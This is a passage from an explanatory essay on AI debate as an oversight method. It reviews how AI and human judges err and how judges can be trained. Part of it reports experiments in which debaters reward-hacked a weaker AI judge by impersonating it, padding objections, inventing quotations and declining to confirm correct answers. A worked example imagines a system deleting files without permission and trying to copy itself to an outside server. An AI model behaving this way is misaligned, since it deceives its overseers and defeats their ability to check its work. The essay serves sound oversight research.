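| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were clearly too large to be due to chance. The human judges in the main debate experiment started at 41%, so they had much more to learn from the debaters than most of these models did.

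The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a wrong general belief, as a simple way to imitate misinformed people. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Debate had raised accuracy among misinformed people from 20% to 44%. The AI judges may have been harder to correct because they were following an instruction, which a good argument does not cancel. Experiments that use models this way could therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

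AI judges also have their own beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that these beliefs inflate the ratings models give to arguments, including when they judge debates. This is almost the opposite of base-rate neglect. A judge should let a well-founded prior affect her verdict, but if she also treats evidence as stronger because it agrees with her prior, she counts the prior twice. In the earlier model, her b would be above 1.

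### Panels of copies

A panel of AI judges is cheap to run, but its members may all be copies of one model. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 54% and 5%.

In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% of the time versus 8.6%). The reverse was true in panels of seven drawn from five different models with varied personas, where minority judges gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64% but did not improve the accuracy of the panels of copies.

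Voting without discussion avoids pressure to conform, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either. Copies of one model share its systematic errors. Even a panel of different models would not correct base-rate neglect if they had all learned it from the same human writing.

### Stronger and weaker advocates

An AI judge may also be swayed by how well a debater argues. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this with simulated appeals based on 15 real cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then read one argument for each side and chose a winner.

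The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half its cases if skill made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

This does not show that the judges made mistakes. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases in which the original judges had disagreed, so there was no agreed right answer, and a judge ought to respond to a better argument. One of their tests does suggest that presentation mattered. When they gave the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, which should have helped a weak advocate that had missed a good point, the gap between advocates hardly changed for most judges.

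A judge that is hard to persuade is not necessarily better. The gap between advocates was smallest when the judge was GPT-5 nano, a small model, with minimal reasoning. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge can look independent because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses almost at random.

In AI safety debates, the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, which removes most of the difference in skill. But one side may still have the harder case to present. A debater who has to explain why the fact that 85% of the city's cabs are one color outweighs an eyewitness's testimony could be at a disadvantage against an equally skilled opponent, and a judge that responds strongly to presentation would increase that disadvantage.

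### Debaters that learn from an AI judge

The experiments described so far did not train the debaters, but debaters can adapt to the judge during training. Kenton and colleagues first trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarded only by a weaker AI judge. The model soon learned to impersonate the judge in its answers and to use authoritative language. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

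Training a critic at the same time largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap from 72.6%. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

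The critic also found ways to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but a short limit leaves less room for a subtle argument. The explanation of the cab problem fits easily into 150 words, but a dispute about which reference class to use might not.

Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations. In that setting, letting the first AI reply to the critic made the judge more reliable.

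Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team, in which debate training made the AI's answers more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The experiments used different models and problems, and Kenton and colleagues note that the other team's AI could solve most of its problems before training. Both show that answers can improve while debaters learn to exploit the judge.

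Kenton and colleagues observed that what the AI learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same across questions, whereas each mathematical skill is useful for only some of them. Base-rate neglect would be an error of this kind, so a debater that learned to distract the judge from a base rate could use the same method in debates about cabs, diseases and falling barrels.

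It may also be hard for an honest debater to learn to correct such an error. In a separate test, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

All of these problems had a definite answer that the researchers could check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible argument when a problem has no such answer. Deciding how much a piece of evidence should count is closer to that kind of problem than to a mathematics problem.

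### What an imitation of human judges would inherit

A developer could collect human verdicts on some debates and train a model to predict what people would decide in others. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would side with the wrong debater in debates like the cab problem. A model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would give the wrong debater a 60% chance of winning.

If the developer used that prediction as the reward, the wrong debater would receive 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the same as the average rewards from human judges. If the developer gave the whole reward to the predicted winner, the wrong debater would receive 1 and the right one 0. The model would remove the random differences between judges but keep their systematic error, and the second method would increase that error's effect on the reward.

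This training could make a good judge worse. A model might initially give the correct 41% chance that the cab was Blue. If most people voted for Blue, training would penalise that answer and teach the model to favour Blue. This may be related to a finding by Bini and colleagues. On questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take, more advanced models gave answers more like people's, even when those answers were inconsistent. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback was partly responsible.

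The model would also inherit people's abilities. If people accept a base-rate argument much more often when it is right than when it is wrong, a model that imitates them well would too. But it could learn this only from debates that include both correct and incorrect versions of the argument. If the human verdicts were mostly about facts in hidden texts, the model would learn little from them about base rates and would rely on whatever it had learned elsewhere.

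The conditions under which people voted would also affect an AI judge trained on their votes. If they voted a day after reading the debate, the judge would learn to vote as though it had forgotten statistics overnight, even though it has the transcript in front of it.

Models trained only on human writing already resemble people in some ways. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) reports that AI models playing jurors stuck to early impressions and favoured defendants with whom they had something in common. But *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4o followed the law more strictly than human judges, who sometimes set it aside to reach a result they thought right. In this respect the model was more like a law student. Such a judge might apply Bayes' rule where a person would hesitate, but it might also apply the wrong rule just as strictly.

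A model trained to imitate human judges would also have weaknesses that people do not share. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, remarks such as "The judge is convinced" in an answer helped to win over a weak AI judge. Few people would fall for this, so debaters have little reason to try it on them. The human verdicts would then contain no examples of people rejecting the trick, and a model trained on them might never learn to reject it.

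## Training and helping judges

Better human verdicts would make debate more reliable and give developers better examples for training AI judges. One way to improve verdicts is to teach judges to recognise correct base-rate and selection arguments, and another is to change the debate so that these arguments are easier to recognise. Psychologists have run many trials of such teaching, but their participants solved written problems rather than judging debates.

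### Teaching people about samples

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught adults and high school students the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample is a better guide than a small one. In the full lesson, which took about 25 minutes, people read a four-page explanation, watched an experimenter draw samples of red and blue gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples. They then commented on everyday situations. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better.

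The experiment had 347 participants. Those who had no lesson used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers, while those who had the full lesson did so in 64%. The share of these statistical answers that were good also rose, from 54% to 71%. As a result, the share of all answers that were good statistical ones doubled, from about 23% to 46%.

Another group read only a one-sentence statement of the principle and a brief example. They did no better than people who read nothing (44% against 42%, a difference that could easily be chance). Yet in Enke's experiment on missing numbers, a one-sentence hint removed most of the typical participant's error. The hint pointed to particular numbers that people had overlooked, whereas people who read the principle had to work out where it applied. A judge may therefore gain more from a question such as "How many records did the debater look through?" than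 from a reminder to think statistically.

People applied what they learned to new subjects. Worked examples about topics such as sport and car repairs helped just as much with problems about personal impressions. In another experiment, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking a statistics course, half at the start of term and half at the end, and pretended to be running a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next season. A good statistical answer is that performance varies and the winner probably had an exceptional year. The share of men who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. The course also helped with a question about batting averages, but not with two others.

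A lesson like this should help a judge who hears an anecdote, because an anecdote is a very small sample. It is less certain to help with base rates, because Fong and colleagues chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically and avoided the famous ones that hardly anyone answers that way.

### Counting cases instead of percentages

The cab problem is easier to follow as a count of 100 cabs than as percentages. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, give the example of a prenatal test for Down syndrome. The condition affects 3% of the pregnancies, and the test detects 75% of these and gives a false positive in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 pregnant women, 300 are carrying a child with Down syndrome,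 and 225 of them test positive. Of the other 9,700 women, 485 test positive. So 225 of the 710 positive results are correct, or about 32%.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solve many more base-rate problems when the numbers are given as natural frequencies (counts of cases). They argued that the mind is adapted to counts because people learned about risks by meeting one case after another. Other psychologists think counts help only because they show which group is part of which, so a good diagram or clearer wording would work too. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe a training experiment by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues that supports the second view. Students learned equally well from lessons worded as chances or as frequencies, as long as both had diagrams.

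*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a meta-analysis of 90 effects from 30 papers, confirmed that natural frequencies help people solve base-rate problems. In the 2017 version, an average of 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities, and 24% did when given natural frequencies. Adding diagrams to the natural frequencies raised the average to 47%.

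About three quarters of people still fail when they see counts (natural frequencies) without a diagram. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many people turn the counts back into probabilities and then get stuck. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those already good with numbers. When Kaplan and Du tried to repeat the laboratory results in statistics classes, changing the format alone made no difference.

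These failure rates probably exaggerate the problem for debate. Participants usually have to work out a probability, while a judge only has to see that 485 false alarms outnumber 225 correct ones. The debater can also do the counting for her in a few words, such as "Of the 29 cabs he would call Blue, 17 are Green." But nobody in these experiments was arguing that the count was irrelevant, as an opposing debater might.

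### What people remember two months later

Training can have large effects at first. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant, but 87% could after learning to translate the percentages into natural frequencies.

The teaching method seems to matter more as time passes. In an experiment Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer published in 2001, some people learned to put numbers into Bayes' formula, and others learned to build grids or trees of counts. As Fenwick and colleagues recount, hardly anyone could solve the problems beforehand. Right after training, accuracy was about 60% with the formula and 75% to 90% with counts. Five weeks later, it had fallen to about 20% with the formula but was still high with counts. However, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70% when they could earn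 a reward for doing well, and some said they had practised for it.

Other trials found a similar pattern. Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour class. Two months later, 47% of those taught with counts solved the problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students, each by one of four methods. All four groups did equally well at first, but after four weeks the group that had learned Bayes' theorem solved fewer problems.

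In a larger trial, Steib and colleagues randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses, which took about 32 minutes, or to a control group that took no course. An answer counted as correct if it was within half a percentage point of the true probability. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average mathematics grades.

| Course | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
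|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as schools teach it | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Square divided into areas, with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

A double tree sorts the same cases in two ways. For the cab problem, it would start at the top with 100 cabs and split them by colour into 15 Blue and 85 Green. The middle row would show the four combinations of colour and testimony: 12, 3, 17 and 68 cabs. The bottom half would regroup these by what the witness would say, with 29 cabs he would call Blue and 71 he would call Green. The diagram thus puts the 12 Blue cabs and the 17 Green cabs that he would call Blue next to each other, and the judge has to compare only those two numbers.

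Teaching counts without a diagram worked no better than the ordinary school method, so grids and trees may explain some of the older trials' success. Counts alone also did little to stop students from giving the test's detection rate as the answer, which is like answering 80% in the cab problem. All three courses with diagrams reduced this error more. Students without a course improved by about 10 points, perhaps because some questions appeared in every test, so trials without a control group may overstate the effect of their lessons.

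Even in the best course, students lost about a quarter of their gain within two months. By then, only half of the students who had learned the double tree with counts still drew one, down from 79% straight after the course. A developer could print a blank double tree next to the debate so that judges don't have to work from memory, and could give a short refresher to judges who work for months.

### Short lessons, forecasting and feedback

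Some researchers have tried even shorter lessons. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical problem. A survey has 995 American participants and five French ones, and someone drawn at random from it loves wine, often goes on strike and has a full month of paid vacation. The description would have to fit French participants 199 times as often as Americans just to make the two nationalities equally likely, yet most people first think the person is French.

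In *Debiasing System 1* (2022), Esther Boissin and colleagues reported that a short explanation of such problems led most people to give the base-rate answer immediately, even under time pressure, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging because a judge has to notice that a base rate matters before she can weigh it. However, the larger group is the right answer in problems like these, so someone who had learned only to pick the larger group would do very well. A better test would sometimes describe a person who grew up in Lyon and votes in French elections. That description could easily be 1,000 times as common among the French participants, so the person would probably be French.

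*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* describes another very short lesson. People answer three trick questions, one of them about base rates, then read the explanations and summarise what they learned. The lesson improved scores on a general test of reflective thinking, which is only indirect evidence that it would help people judge base-rate arguments better.

Forecasting is closer to what a judge does, because nobody tells a forecaster which base rate to use. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues tested a lesson of less than an hour in four years of forecasting tournaments on world events. The lesson taught forecasters to look for a reference class, meaning similar past events whose outcomes suggest a starting probability. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, measured by the average squared gap between people's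 probabilities and what happened. The lesson also taught several other principles, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reference classes. Still, this is better evidence than a test in which the stated base rate is always the right one, because a forecaster who chose a bad reference class would usually have scored worse.

Practice with feedback corrects base-rate neglect slowly. In *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel gave participants a problem like the cab problem many times and showed them the outcome each time, yet many continued to neglect the base rate. Participants who were not told the base rate or the accuracy of the evidence, and had to rely on the outcomes, ended up closer to the right answer. The researchers think the stated figures made people confident in a wrong answer, so they paid less attention to the feedback.

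Single outcomes are also weak feedback. When the witness in the cab problem says "Blue", he is right 41% of the time. In ten such cases, he has about a 40% chance of being right at least five times. A judge who always believed him could easily finish a practice session thinking her method worked. A tally of 100 cases would make the mistake much easier to see.

In experiments by Enke and by Farina and colleagues, feedback did not remove selection neglect either. In an AI debate on a question that nobody can check, the judge gets no feedback, so she has to practice on questions with known answers.

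### A judging sheet for three incidents

A judge who has forgotten her training, or never had any, could still follow a form. Suppose two AIs are debating whether a particular AI system is unsafe. Of 1,000 comparable systems, 50 are unsafe. One debater argues that this one is too, citing three incidents in test runs when it deleted files without permission. They sound alarming, but the judge needs to know how often an ordinary system does this in the same number of runs. An ordinary system would have three such incidents on average, and an unsafe one six.

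If incidents happen independently, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the average is λ:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

The sheet turns this into counts of systems.

| Line on the sheet | Unsafe systems | Ordinary systems |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are among 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Average number of incidents in this many runs | 6 | 3 |
| Chance of exactly three incidents | 8.9% | 22.4% |
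| Systems that would have exactly three | 4.5 | 213 |

Out of about 217 systems with exactly three incidents, only 4.5 are unsafe, so the chance that this system is unsafe has fallen from 5% to about 2%. The three incidents are evidence that it is safe, because an unsafe system would probably have had more. A developer might still refuse to release a system with a 2% chance of being unsafe, but the debater who called it unsafe should lose.

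All this assumes that the log contains only three incidents. If the debater would cite three incidents from any log with three or more, the judge has learned only that the log contains at least three. This is true of 94% of unsafe systems and 58% of ordinary ones, so the probability that the system is unsafe rises slightly, to 8%. The next table compares the correct answer with that of a judge who understands the incidents but ignores the base rate.

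| Incidents in the full log | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability of "unsafe" | Probability if the judge ignores the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 0.4 | 2% | 28% |
| At least 3, total unknown | 1.6 | 8% | 62% |
| Exactly 6 | 3.2 | 14% | 76% |
| Exactly 9 | 25 | 57% | 96% |

The same three examples could come from any of these logs. Knowing the total number of incidents makes a large difference. A judge who knows that the total is three reaches the right verdict even if she ignores the base rate, but when the total is six, she needs the base rate as well.

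The sheet can also mislead. If one faulty tool caused all three incidents, they were not independent and the Poisson formula does not apply. Counting also treats every incident as equally serious. Suppose the log shows that the system once tried to copy itself to an outside server, and that one in 1,000 ordinary systems does this, compared with one in ten unsafe systems. That single incident has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 5% to 84%. The sheet should therefore include a question about how often ordinary systems do what the log describes, so that the judge does not dismiss strong evidence as an anecdote.

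### Rules for evidence

A developer could build parts of this sheet into the rules of the debate. The rules might require the judge to state a probability before reading, and debaters to name the reference class behind every base rate. Debaters might also have to give the source of each example and say how many cases they chose it from. A checklist could remind the judge to look for all of this.

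Asking people for a prior is easy, but it does not ensure that they use it. In one of Howe and colleagues' experiments, people who had to draw their own prior neglected it more often than people who saw one on a chart. Keeping the base rate in front of the judge while she reads may work better. A prior she makes up without relevant knowledge could also be worse than none.

Making debaters name a reference class gives their opponents something definite to attack. "Most such systems are safe" is hard to dispute, but if a debater says "950 of the 1,000 systems tested last year were safe", the opponent can reply that those systems were much smaller than the one under debate. Debaters would still prefer classes that favour their own side. Having them choose a class before they learn which side they will argue would remove that motive.

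Better evidence supports the rule about totals. In the experiments on selected evidence, people who knew the total corrected much of their error, and people who also saw what the missing cases were probably like made almost no error. So it would be better for debaters to state the total and show what the other cases were like. They would need a log to prove this, because a debater could hide some of the cases, as some of Zhang's sellers did.

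Checklists have a less promising record. The AI-written list of research points in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did not make people more accurate. That list covered the subject of each question, not the quality of the evidence, so a list about base rates and selection might do better. An AI assistant could also fill in the sheet for the judge. AISI lists as an open question whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically.

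| Measure | Tested outside debates | Tested in debates |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on samples or Bayes' rule | Yes, with gains that partly fade | No |
| Counts and tree diagrams | Yes, but many people still fail | No |
| Prior stated before reading | Yes, and many people then neglect it | Used, but not compared with leaving it out |
| Named reference class | Only as part of a wider forecasting course | No |
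| Total number of cases behind each example | Yes, with incomplete correction | No |
| Source for every example | Not for base rates or selection | Used for quotations, but not for statistics |
| Checklist for the judge | Yes, a related list did not help | No |

The entries under "debates" refer to known experiments with human judges. Changing the structure of debate, such as by having an estimator assign the probabilities, would be a separate remedy.

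These measures should be tested one at a time because they take up words and attention. A debater with 150 words who must state a source, a class and a total for each example will have less room to explain why they matter. Judges may also get tired of long forms. A first experiment could compare ordinary debates with debates that differ only in requiring totals, since this rule has the most direct laboratory support and a log makes it easy to enforce.

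### When a judge trusts statistics too much

The main objection to these measures is that a judge who learns to trust statistics becomes easier to fool with misleading ones. Suppose the log in the earlier example contains six incidents. With a base rate of 5%, the system has a 14% chance of being unsafe. But if its developer trained it by an unusual method, and 30% of systems trained that way are unsafe, the correct probability is 58%, provided this is the better reference class. A debater who quotes the true figure of 5% for all systems would then mislead even a judge who fills in the sheet correctly, and her wrong answer would seem more rigorous because she had calculated it.

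A narrower reference class is not always better, either. If the 30% came from three unsafe systems out of ten, it could easily be far from the true rate. The judge has to weigh how closely a class matches the case against how much data there is on that class, and a lesson in Bayes' rule does not teach her to do that.

False charges of cherry-picking are just as dangerous. Suppose a debater presents nine incidents, the only nine in the log, and the correct probability is 57%. If the opponent persuades the judge that the incidents were handpicked and therefore worthless, the judge will go back to 5% and pick the wrong side. A rule requiring debaters to state how many incidents the log contains would help, because the judge could see that none had been left out.

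Researchers should therefore score training on discrimination, the judge's ability to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. Psychologists often measure this with a quantity called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of correct arguments that a judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect ones. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts correct and incorrect arguments at the same rate has a d′ of 0. The table compares two imaginary lessons, assuming that half of the arguments are correct and that the verdict depends on whether the judge accepts the argument.

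| Judges | Correct arguments accepted | Incorrect arguments accepted | Right verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 |
| After lesson A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 |
| After lesson B | 70% | 20% | 75% | 1.37 |

Lesson A doubled the share of correct arguments that judges accepted, but it did so by making them more willing to accept any argument, not by teaching them which ones to accept. A test that used only correct arguments would still favour lesson A.

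Lesson A could make judges less accurate once debaters adapt to it. If the training teaches debaters that statistics win, they will use more bad statistics. Suppose four out of five base-rate arguments become incorrect. Untrained judges would then reach the right verdict 72% of the time, because they reject most base-rate arguments. Judges who had taken lesson A would be right only 48% of the time, and those who had taken lesson B would be right 78% of the time.

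Few of the training trials measured overcorrection. The problems Steib and colleagues used could detect one kind, because students had to combine the base rate with the evidence and would have been wrong to just repeat the base rate. But the base rate they received always came from the right reference class.

Fong and colleagues came closer, because they included problems in which the sample was already large enough. In one, a brewery suspects that new bottles are jamming its machinery, and the foreman tests 300 cases of them, but only after mechanics have carefully adjusted the machines. The correct objection is that the test was biased, not that it was too small. Seven problems allowed this kind of false objection. People almost never made it in three of them, and in a fourth they made it about 10% of the time whether or not they had a lesson. In the other three, about 16% of trained people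 made it, compared with 10% of untrained people. The lesson therefore caused some misplaced criticism, but this effect was much smaller than the improvement it brought elsewhere.

That is a good sign for teaching, although nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead the participants. Lessons for debate judges could use paired cases like those in the experiment proposed earlier, where the same argument is right in one case and wrong in the other. Judges would practise on some pairs and take the test on new ones. Debaters will look for whatever the lessons don't cover, so developers should repeat the test with arguments from debaters trained against those same judges.
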